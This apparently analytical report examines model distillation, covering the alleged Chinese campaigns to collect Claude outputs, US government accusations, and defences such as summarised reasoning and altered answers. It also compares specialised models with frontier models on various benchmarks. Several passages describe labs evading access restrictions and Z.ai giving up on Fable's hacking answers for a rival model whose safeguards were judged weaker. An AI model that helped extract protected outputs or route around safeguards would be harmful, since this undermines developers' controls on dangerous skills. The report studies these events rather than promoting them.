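loss = −Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*),

where *p*(*w*) is the probability that the teacher gives to a possible next token *w*, *q*(*w*) is the student's probability, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 2%. The student then learns the right answer and also which wrong answers are plausible.

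In the loose sense of distillation, the student trains only on the teacher's text, so it gets "Canberra" but not the probabilities the teacher gave the alternatives. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal the full probabilities, so rivals can distil these models only in this loose sense. Interconnects prefers the term "synthetic data", and notes that much of the work is using a strong model to clean up or filter existing data.

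DeepSeek used the loose method when it trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1. It tested the students on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, on MATH, a broader set of competition problems, and on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
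| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Smaller students score lower, and the drop is much larger on GPQA than on MATH. The smallest student keeps 89% of the largest student's score on MATH but 54% on GPQA. GPQA is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%. Counting only points above that level, the smallest student keeps 24% of the largest student's GPQA score.

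How well a small model learns a skill through distillation depends on the skill's difficulty as well as its breadth. The GPQA results support the usual view that narrow skills are easier to copy than broad knowledge. But AIME is as narrow as MATH, and the smallest student keeps only 40% of the largest student's score on it. A specialist lab that distils a small model for a narrow field should therefore expect good results on routine problems and much worse ones on hard problems.

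The savings in compute also depended on the test. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score severalfold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude, or at least a hundredfold, on MATH. These estimates include the student's compute but not the teacher's. A follower that copies another developer's model doesn't have to supply the teacher's compute, but that compute is still part of the industry's total.

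More recent results suggest that savings across many skills are closer to the lower figure. Olmo 3, from late 2025, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's mini models, which it distils from its larger ones, plausibly have several times fewer parameters. Voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though such votes understate differences on hard tasks. Mini models also often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match it on all skills.

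A student model can also surpass its teacher. According to Interconnects, Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. Anthropic could choose the best data and had full access to the teacher, which an outside follower lacks. Researchers have also found many cases where a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, so a follower has to experiment to find out which outputs help.

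Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has since reported large gains in programming, logical reasoning and software tool use from the company's own distillation experiments, which used fewer exchanges than Chinese labs had collected. A student model could also improve in biology or hacking even when the training exchanges contained little about either, because better reasoning helps with nearly every task. That seems to conflict with the Qwen results, where broad science knowledge transferred poorly. Both could be right if the student in Anthropic's tests already had the relevant knowledge and lacked only the skill to use it. Anthropic gave no figures for the spread to other fields, and the finding supports its case for stronger action against copying, so independent researchers would need to repeat the test.

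### What American companies disclosed

The accusations against Chinese labs became much more specific in February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini but did not attribute it to Chinese labs. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese labs: 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

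The MiniMax campaign is the most revealing, because Anthropic detected it before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. A follower that trains on a leader's outputs can therefore start learning from a new model almost at once, although it still needs months to turn what it collects into a product.

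Later disclosures described campaigns that were much larger. In June Anthropic wrote to two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, as eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports. By September Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese labs, and gave totals for five of them:

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
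|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Xiaomi, best known for its phones, also makes the MiMo models. The other two labs were MiniMax and SenseTime, an older AI company.

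The totals in the table cover different periods, so ranking by them is misleading. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Judgements about copying can also go out of date quickly. In February, Interconnects reasonably predicted that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, but five months later DeepSeek was generating that many about every four hours.

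Exchange counts are a poor measure of how much a student model learned. In most of its requests, Z.ai had Claude clean up material that Z.ai had already collected. DeepSeek and Moonshot are accused of passing some of their customers' requests to Claude, presenting its answers as their own models', and saving at least some of the exchanges for training. If this is true, some people who praised Kimi or DeepSeek had been using Claude. Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant, for example to help build the practice tasks that its models use in reinforcement learning.

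All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused labs and alone has the records. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, cautions in its October 2026 report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified the counts in Anthropic's earlier disclosures. Anthropic also argues that copying strengthens the case for export controls, a policy it already favoured. OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic's, has also said that Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models, which makes that general claim harder to dismiss. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Chinese researchers have also shown that Chinese developers distilled Western models.

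### The government's accusations

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing groups based mainly in China of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he believes the copiers can't reproduce the full capabilities of American AI and instead make similar models to sell for less. Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American companies and help them develop defences. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) considered these measures reasonable but too weak to stop the copying, and criticised the memo for leaving out tighter chip controls.

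In a joint advisory on September 8, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies added that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that they did not allege that the government directed the campaigns.

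The most useful part of the advisory is its lists of the models each company allegedly used to train its own, but the lists have problems. The agencies listed 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so DeepSeek can't have used them to train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept updating both models, but then most of the list has no bearing on how DeepSeek first caught up with o1. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose parameters OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

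The claim about Kimi K3 is also doubtful. The agencies alleged that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3, and Kratsios had made a similar accusation in the summer. But Fable 5 was at most seven weeks old when Moonshot released K3, and restrictions on Fable 5 began on June 12, according to eWeek. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, concluded from the timing that Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot's campaigns as aimed at its Opus models. The only distillation case it mentions involving Fable is one in which Z.ai tried to copy the model's hacking skills and gave up. The government may have evidence that Anthropic lacks, but the public evidence makes older Claude models a much more likely source of training data for K3 than Fable 5.

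### China's reply

China's Commerce Ministry responded the next day that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique commonly used by developers everywhere, including American ones. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and threatened to retaliate if it acted against Chinese companies on these grounds. Chen and Li, writing for the state-run Global Times, also objected that the agencies had published accusations without evidence.

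The ministry is right that distillation is common practice. Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that it is "not inherently nefarious", citing Google's Gemini Flash models, which Google distils from larger Gemini models. Academics also routinely distil commercial models for research. Thinking Machines, an American company, used a Kimi model from its Chinese rival Moonshot to generate training data. The advisory's defenders can reply that Moonshot had published that model for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids rivals to train on Claude and doesn't serve China at all. On this view, the dispute is about permission, so showing that distillation is common doesn't settle it.

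American companies have also been accused of using material without permission. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that authors, artists and news organisations are suing several of them for training on copyrighted work. Some Chinese critics of the distillation accusations have interests of their own. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng disputing the Alibaba accusation. He used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

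### How much copying explains

Whether or not the copying was fair, it may not explain how Chinese labs keep up. The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the labs' strategy. The scale shows that the labs found the data worth collecting, but they could still have made most of their progress by other means. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

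The volumes were large enough to matter. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would make the February total 150 to 400 billion tokens. The example answers used to train Olmo 3 totalled 20 billion tokens, and about 4 billion can be enough to distil R1, according to Epoch AI. Lambert concluded that the data could meaningfully improve the later stages of training at MiniMax and Moonshot, but did not consider it a crucial factor in what Chinese models can do.

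Lambert's main reason is that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning. A teacher's transcript shows the student what a good solution looks like, but in reinforcement learning the student has to attempt tasks itself. Another model's attempts can't replace its own, because the two models make different mistakes. Generating these attempts takes most of the compute, so a follower can't avoid it by copying. Lambert describes training on a leader's answers as only the start of a long process, most useful when a model enters an unfamiliar field.

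Copying may still make reinforcement learning cheaper. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and that Alibaba used Claude to help build practice tasks. Grading provides the reward signal for tasks that a program can't check. A lab with too few chips would still have to run the training, but would need fewer people to prepare it and would waste less compute on badly designed tasks.

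The history of the gap between the best American and Chinese models counts somewhat against copying as the main cause of the convergence. Reading approximate values from Epoch AI's chart, SCSP puts the gap at 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before or soon after the start of the campaigns that the agencies described, and the gap then widened while the campaigns continued. But earlier copying may have gone unreported, and the gap might have widened further without copying. SCSP also warns that benchmarks can't separate China's own progress from the effects of distillation.

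Efficient engineering is another explanation with solid evidence. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had cut the calculations a model needs to relate words to one another by a factor of about ten. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published such designs, and others can check that they work. These savings don't rule out copying, since a lab that trains on a leader's answers still benefits from a model that needs less computation.

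Epoch AI guesses that copying narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. This guess lies between Lambert's view and the government's, and it fits the experiments best.

### Kimi K3's weak hacking results

K3's uneven abilities may show what distillation leaves out. K3 came close to the frontier on programming and agent tasks, but scored less than half as high as the leading American models on ExploitBench. One explanation, from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, is that Anthropic's safeguards block requests for advanced attacks, so a data set built from Claude's answers would contain few examples of them. The government testers saw the American models' full hacking ability only because they had switched those safeguards off, which Moonshot could not have done.

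This is plausible, but other facts weaken it. K3 was also poor at advanced mathematics, which no safeguard blocks, so it may struggle with very hard problems in general. Moonshot may have put little effort into hacking, since none of the 35 benchmarks it published tested hacking. Anthropic itself also found that distilled reasoning improves hacking even without hacking examples, which suggests the gap should have been smaller.

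Moonshot's K3.1 Pro weakens the explanation. By October it did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on AISI's new simulated networks. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to selected customers and had seen no attempts to distil it by September. Moonshot may have learned from another company's model, but it may also have closed much of the gap through its own reinforcement learning. If blocked outputs cause a gap, it may therefore last only until the follower trains the missing skill itself.

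Z.ai's experience is better evidence that safeguards can obstruct copying. Before releasing GLM-5.3, it tried to collect solutions to hacking problems from Fable, but eventually gave up because Anthropic's safeguards had made the answers less useful. It then turned to an older Claude model and to another American lab's best model, whose safeguards Z.ai's employees judged weaker. Anthropic's safeguards protected Fable but did not stop Z.ai from learning the skill from another lab's model.

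### If leaders restrict their best models

A leader could reduce copying by keeping its best models for its own use or for selected customers. The simplified spillover model gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose that a share *c* of what the follower learns from the leader comes from training on released models, and that the leader now holds each model back for *H* months. Then, once the lag has settled,

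new lag = old lag + *c* × *H*.

The lag grows by less than the delay because the follower continues its own research and still learns through papers and staff. DeepSeek researchers forecast that the lag could double if copying stopped, which implies that *c* is about a half. At that value, if the leader held its models back for three months, a five-month lag would grow to 6.5 months. But the follower would appear to the public to be 3.5 months behind, because the leader's newest public model would be three months old.

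Stopping copying altogether would have a larger effect, raising the lag from five months to ten on the same forecast. But the formula probably understates what secrecy can achieve, because a leader that keeps a model completely secret also withholds proof that its new methods work.

Withholding models is expensive for a company that depends on selling access to them. Interconnects doubts that any leading lab will soon stop offering its models to outside developers. Labs can instead keep selling access while making their models' outputs less useful for training. For example, Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic's early results in October suggested that its new measures had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data. Fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests risked being blocked by mistake, and some developers had to update their software.

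The largest campaigns collected so much more than they needed that even a cut of 90% to 99% might not have stopped them. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 1.5 trillion tokens. A 99% cut would leave 15 billion, nearly four times what Epoch AI says can be enough to distil R1. The same cut would leave Xiaomi's much smaller campaign with about 40 million tokens, probably too few to be of much use. The calculation is crude, because many exchanges were never meant as training data and the safeguards may have removed the most valuable material first. Still, the safeguards probably hurt small followers more than large ones.

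The NSA, CISA and FBI also advised companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A follower that trained on such answers would get a worse model and might not know why. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would also get worse answers without being told.

Followers that lost access to the leading American models would keep what they had already learned. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* quotes Kratsios' April memo, in which he wrote that labs that rely on distillation build on "fragile foundations". CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers lock in gains for China's AI industry with each generation of American models they distil. The two views are compatible, because a lab that was cut off would keep its gains but need a new source of progress to keep pace. Chinese labs can also distil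 one another's models, many of which are open-weight, so a single lab that still had access to an American model could pass on much of what it learned to the rest.

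## Controlled comparisons of specialised and general models

A specialist lab's extra training has to make its model better in the chosen field than both the original model and the leading general models. Researchers compare the specialised model with its base model to isolate the effect of specialising. They also compare it with a frontier model, which is usually much larger and has different training data. Many specialised models outperform their base model but still perform worse than frontier models.

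### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a specialised model with 50 billion parameters that Bloomberg, the financial data company, built from scratch using training data that was about half financial. Training took about 53 days on 512 Nvidia chips, and *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost at $2.67 million.

Against general models of similar size and age, the approach worked. BloombergGPT beat the largest of them, BLOOM, on all five public finance tests, although BLOOM's training had used 2.2 times as much compute. (Only a third of BLOOM's training data was in English, which made it a fairly weak rival.) But OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as Bloomberg's paper. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, gave it the same tests, and also listed the best small model that researchers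 had trained for each single task:

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the mood of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging the mood towards a particular subject | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering questions about company figures | 43 | 76 | 61 |

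GPT-4 scored higher than BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks. BloombergGPT's financial training explains little of its lead on the other task, because GPT-NeoX, a general model trained with a third of the compute, also scored 61 on it. Li and colleagues took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper, which used plain prompts without instructions, so better prompting might have narrowed some of the gaps.

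The small models did better against GPT-4 than BloombergGPT did. They beat GPT-4 by nine points on headlines and by 26 on names, though each could do only one task. The model that found names also depended on closely matched training data, scoring 83 after training on similar agreements and 17 after training on general text. BloombergGPT, which specialised in finance as a whole, therefore lost to a bigger general model on most tasks and to much smaller models on all of them.

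### Medical models against their own base models

Medicine is the most studied field, and the results conflict. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani et al., 2024) compared ten medical language models with the general models they were built from. Most of the medical models had received further pretraining on medical text such as research papers. The researchers searched for the best prompt for each model separately, and counted a win only if the difference was statistically significant. On medical knowledge questions asked without worked examples, the medical models won 9% of the comparisons, tied 56% and lost 35%.

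When they then chose prompts to suit only the medical model and counted any difference in score as a win, the medical models' share of wins rose to 74%. For one pair of models, apart from the choice of examples, the prompts that suited each differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer". None of the papers introducing these models had fully allowed for such effects, so many of their reported gains may not have been real.

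The medical training had some value as a starting point. When Jeong and colleagues trained both models of each pair on a test's own practice questions, the medical models won 54% of the comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none. The average gain was only 1.6 percentage points, and 91% of the comparisons on questions about patients' notes were ties.

More recent models show clearer gains. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and calculated a win rate for each, roughly how often it beat the others. MedGemma, Google's medical version of its open-weight Gemma 3, had a win rate of 50% at its larger size, compared with 46% for Gemma 3, and 38% at its smaller size, compared with 32%. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) found a gain of 6.8 points for the smaller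 MedGemma, to 53.3%.

Neither study chose a separate prompt for each model, so the objection from 2024 still partly applies. But prompts probably don't explain gains that held across most of the Medmarks benchmarks. Better training methods are a likelier reason for the change. The older medical models learned mostly from public papers that their base models might already have seen.

A specialised model's advantage may disappear when models are given source material. *MedMeta* (2026) tested models on drawing conclusions from several medical studies. MedGemma did better than Gemma when both worked from memory, but not detectably better when both received source material. Buskila found that giving models retrieved passages did not significantly help either model. The results probably differ because source studies contain most of what a summary needs, while a passage retrieved for an exam question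 may not contain the answer. Medical tuning can also make a model worse. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medical version of Meta's Llama 3.1 understood medical jargon less well than the original and was more overconfident about it.

### Medical models against the frontier

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Baichuan on its medical model of the same name, says the model outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI compiled. GPT-5.2 did better in two tests by others. On *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which used 2,756 cases from online medical communities, GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% and Baichuan-M3 25.6%. On the open-ended part of Medmarks, GPT-5.2's win rate was 64% and Baichuan-M3's 57%.

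Baichuan's training method may explain its good result on HealthBench. The company rewarded its model for meeting lists of specific criteria, with another AI model checking each one, and HealthBench grades answers in much the same way. But LiveMedBench also uses lists of criteria, so familiarity with the format can't be the full explanation. LiveMedBench has weaknesses too, since a small AI model wrote its criteria from doctors' replies and its automatic scores correlated only moderately (0.54) with physicians' scores.

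In October 2026 a second medical model outscored frontier models on HealthBench. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *HuatuoGPT-3* that their 27-billion-parameter model scored 71.4 on the professional version, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Their method uses reinforcement learning from the start but mixes in answers from a stronger source, dropping each one once the model's own answers are as good. With 20,000 training examples, the method scored 67.2 on the main HealthBench test, 7.4 points more than reinforcement learning alone. It is promising, but given Baichuan's experience, a lead on HealthBench needs confirmation on other tests.

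Clinicians in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) rated OpenEvidence, a specialised tool, above three general models for accuracy. They judged a whole product, including its sources, so the result can't be credited to specialised training alone.

### Small models tuned for one task

The best evidence for specialising outside medicine comes from materials science. In *FrontierMat*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 330 multiple-choice problems, each asking what a recent study found. They adapted Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B, which has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. They continued its pretraining on 10.9 billion tokens, mostly from 2.1 million materials papers, then trained it on 133,000 examples of instructions and answers. Its score on the problems rose from 36.7% to 55.4%, compared with 53.7% for GPT-6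 Astra and 47.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The lead over GPT-6 Astra is well within the margin of error, so the two are best treated as level.

The continued pretraining needed an estimated 2 × 10^20 operations, about a fifty-thousandth of the number for DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining, and would cost between about $240 and $1,100. Both estimates use the same method as those for V4 Pro. They leave out preparing the papers, the experiments, the later training stages and, above all, Alibaba's cost of training Qwen.

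Some of the improvement may be in answering style. Most of the problems had several correct options, and a single wrong choice reduced the score to zero, while an incomplete answer earned half marks. The prompts did not include this scoring rule, and the general models might have scored higher if they had. Four of the five general models chose every correct option plus at least one wrong one on 35% to 49% of these problems. GPT-6 Astra did so on 19% and the adapted model on 5%. Still, the adapted model gained 8.6 and 14 points on two public materials tests, which suggests that it learned some materials science as well.

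Other small models have beaten the frontier on narrower tasks:

- **Sorting security documents.** In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), a tuned model beat frontier models by 15 to 20 points at sorting documents into 51 subcategories. Most of what it gained from tuning was the habit of sticking to the prescribed categories.
- **Structural mechanics.** *OraclePhys* (2026) used 4,000 computer-labelled structures to train an 8-billion-parameter model to find the critical storey of a building. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 30 percentage points, even when Opus had 32 worked examples. Opus did about as well as a 30-line formula.
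- **Neuroscience.** In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 20,000 verified facts beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by an average of 4.8 points on questions that required linking several facts.

The general models had no comparable training for these tasks. The comparison is fair for a customer choosing between a tuned model and an ordinary subscription, but it doesn't show that a small model is inherently better. According to the neuroscience paper, the same training would probably improve a frontier model too.

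Developers' own tests can also exaggerate a specialist's strength. In the security study, the specialist's lead shrank to 7.4 points on real documents. PentestAgent, a specialised system that looks for security flaws, scored 74.2% on its developers' targets but 21% on a shared benchmark, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026). Similarly, when the FrontierMat researchers tried one of their training methods on a much smaller model, it added 23.5 points on problems they had set aside for testing but 2.5 on FrontierMat.

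### Why narrow training can save compute

A specialised model can be smaller than a general one because it doesn't need most of the skills required to handle any request. The main benefit is a lower running cost. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites an estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. A small model can also run on a customer's own machine, so a hospital or security team doesn't have to send confidential documents to an outside company.

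The saving in training is smaller if a lab pretrains its own model. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by a team at the data company DatologyAI, tested mixing a small specialised data set into pretraining from the beginning instead of adding it at the end. This cut the tokens needed for a given result by a factor of up to 1.75 in chemistry, music and mathematical proofs. In the fields least like ordinary web text, a model with 1 billion parameters beat a conventionally trained one with 3 billion. These savings are useful but far too small to offset a tenfold gap in compute, and a lab that starts from someone else's finished model can't use the method.

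Some fields also make reinforcement learning cheap because a program can check the answers. The building models came with exact labels from a simulation, so nobody had to pay engineers to label them. But in those fields, a general model may be able to run the checking program itself and get the answer without special training. Medicine lacks exact checks for most advice, so Baichuan had to build a system that split its model's answers into individual claims and searched medical sources for each one.

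Private data may be the strongest advantage, since rivals can't download it. BloombergGPT is weak evidence against this, because Bloomberg's own articles and analyses made up only 0.7% of the training data, while financial web pages made up 42%. The materials model likewise learned mainly from published papers. General labs could collect most of this text too, so neither project shows how much private data would help.

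### Why general models catch up

Many specialist tasks depend on general skills. Apart from one sentiment-analysis test, GPT-4's largest advantage over BloombergGPT was on questions that required calculations with company figures. Yan and colleagues examined the worst medical answers of leading models and found that few of the failures came from missing knowledge. In 35% to 48% of the failures, the model did not apply what it knew to the particular patient. Training on more medical text would probably not have helped much with these cases.

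General models also did better on *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning from experimental evidence and images. Four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%, and 24 general models averaged 37.3%. The two groups also differed in size and training, so this comparison is more useful for choosing between the two kinds of model than for measuring the effect of specialising.

Each new general model raises the standard in every field. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) introduced a medical model that beat all other open models on HealthBench. The model's win rate on the checkable part of Medmarks was 55%, up from 50% for its base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. But Alibaba's next generation, Qwen3, included a general model of similar size that reached 56%. Baichuan-M2 still led this model on open-ended questions, 48% to 41%. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern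 in smaller models. Two medically tuned models scored 17% and 20% higher than their base models, but an untuned Qwen3 model had the best average.

If training for particular tasks gave large, lasting advantages, customers would gain a lot by switching between the leading models. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) found that different models led in different tasks, including different kinds of coding. But across 14 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 97.6% of the best score, so choosing the best model for each benchmark would have added only 2.4 points. These were all broad models from large labs, and a model tuned for a single coding task might have a bigger lead.

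### When a specialist comes out ahead

A specialist that starts from an open-weight model overtakes the best general model only if

gain from specialising > base model's deficit in the field.

FrontierMat and Medmarks provide both quantities. The figures are percentage points of score for FrontierMat and of win rate for Medmarks, so they are comparable only within a row:

| Specialist | Test | Base model's deficit | Gain from specialising | Result |
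|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Qwen3.5 | FrontierMat | 17.0 | 18.7 | Level with GPT-6 Astra |
| Baichuan-M3 | Medmarks, open-ended | 12.3 | 5.2 | Behind GPT-5.2 |
| MedGemma, 27 billion parameters | Medmarks, checkable | 20.2 | 4.1 | Behind Gemini 3 Pro |
| MedGemma, 4 billion parameters | Medmarks, checkable | 34.2 | 5.7 | Behind Gemini 3 Pro |

A base model can trail a frontier model by more than specialised training usually adds. On an astronomy test in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 67% and the larger Gemma 4 model scored 39%. A specialist built on that Gemma model would have to gain 28 points to match GPT-5.5.

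Gains should be largest where general training covers a field poorly, or where the task has rules that a general model can't infer, as in the security categories. German medical text is an example of poor coverage. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that adapting a 7-billion-parameter model to it raised the model's win rate against a 24-billion-parameter general model about 3.5-fold, though this doesn't show that the smaller model won most of the time. The adapted models also sometimes mixed languages. Gains should be smallest on familiar content. On one older materials exam, the adapted Qwen scored 94.9%, compared with 94.8% before adaptation.

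Tuned models did well on FrontierMat and the neuroscience questions, both of which require a good deal of reasoning, so it is less clear that general models win whenever a task needs reasoning. Perhaps general reasoning is an advantage only until a specialised model has been trained on enough good examples of the reasoning its field requires. Most of these studies are in medicine and science, so the results could differ in law or in finance today.

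All of the comparisons are snapshots. If the frontier improves steadily on a test and the specialist stands still, the specialist's lead lasts for

(gain from specialising − base model's deficit) / frontier's monthly improvement.

The adapted Qwen beat GPT-6 Astra by 1.7 points. If that lead was real and the frontier gained one point a month, it would last less than two months. The specialist could then regain the lead by repeating its training on a newer open-weight model, provided that open models stayed as close to the frontier and the training still added as much. The training may add less to newer models. Jeong and colleagues found that, after training on each test's practice questions, medical models built on the newer Llama 3 tended to beat their base models less often than those built on Llama 2. Different developers had made these models by different methods, so the trend is only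 suggestive. A firmer test would apply the same specialised training to several generations of base model and compare each result with the frontier models of the time.

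## Case reports of labs that led in one field

Company histories show what happens after a specialised model takes the lead, as rivals respond and costs mount, which a controlled test on a single day cannot show. The best-documented cases come from image and video generation, because voting sites rank those models continually. The sites use blind votes and the same rating scale as Arena's text ranking, on which a 100-point lead means voters prefer the leader 64% of the time.

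### Image generation

Specialist labs were the early leaders in generating images from text. *Image Generators in the Arena*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes an early ranking in which Midjourney v6 had 1,176 points and Stable Diffusion 3, a 2024 model from the start-up Stability AI, had 1,156. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 was a distant third.

By February 2026 the general labs were ahead of the specialists. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena*, which reproduces Arena's results, puts OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 first with 1,248 points, followed by two Google models. The highest-ranked specialist was Black Forest Labs, a German company, in fifth place with 1,169. At those scores, voters would have preferred OpenAI's picture to Black Forest Labs' about 61% of the time. Midjourney was not in the top six, but it had no interface for outside programs at the time of the earlier ranking, so Arena may never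 have tested it. The specialists' lead had ended in less than two years, though the two rankings don't show when.

### Kling, which led twice

Kuaishou, which runs one of China's largest short-video apps, has sold a video generator called Kling since 2024. Pandaily, a Chinese technology news site, reports that Kling 1.6 Pro, released in December 2024, took first place in Artificial Analysis' ranking, ahead of Google's Veo 2. Kling had lost that lead by August 7, 2025, when The Information's *Chinese Models Lead the Pack on Video AI, for Now* put ByteDance first and third, Google second, and Kling fifth and seventh.

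Kling soon regained the lead. Kling AI (2025) announced on October 2 that its 2.5 Turbo model, released less than a week earlier, ranked first in both text-to-video and image-to-video generation. By early April 2026, Alibaba's HappyHorse and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 had overtaken it. Kling's first lead therefore lasted at most about eight months and its second at most six.

Kling's finances are unusually well documented because Kuaishou has brought in outside investors. Kuaishou Technology's *Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions in Relation to the Subscription* (2026), a stock-exchange filing, gives Kling's 2025 revenue as about RMB1.1 billion ($160 million). DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏*, a critical opinion column, puts Kling's loss that year at about RMB1.9 billion. These figures imply spending of roughly RMB3 billion ($440 million), or nearly three yuan for each yuan of revenue.

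Kuaishou's way of specialising is expensive. It had to develop its own video models, and each new version had to compete with companies several times its size. By contrast, the small materials-science model that matched GPT-6 Astra needed only about $1,000 of further pretraining, because it started from Alibaba's finished model.

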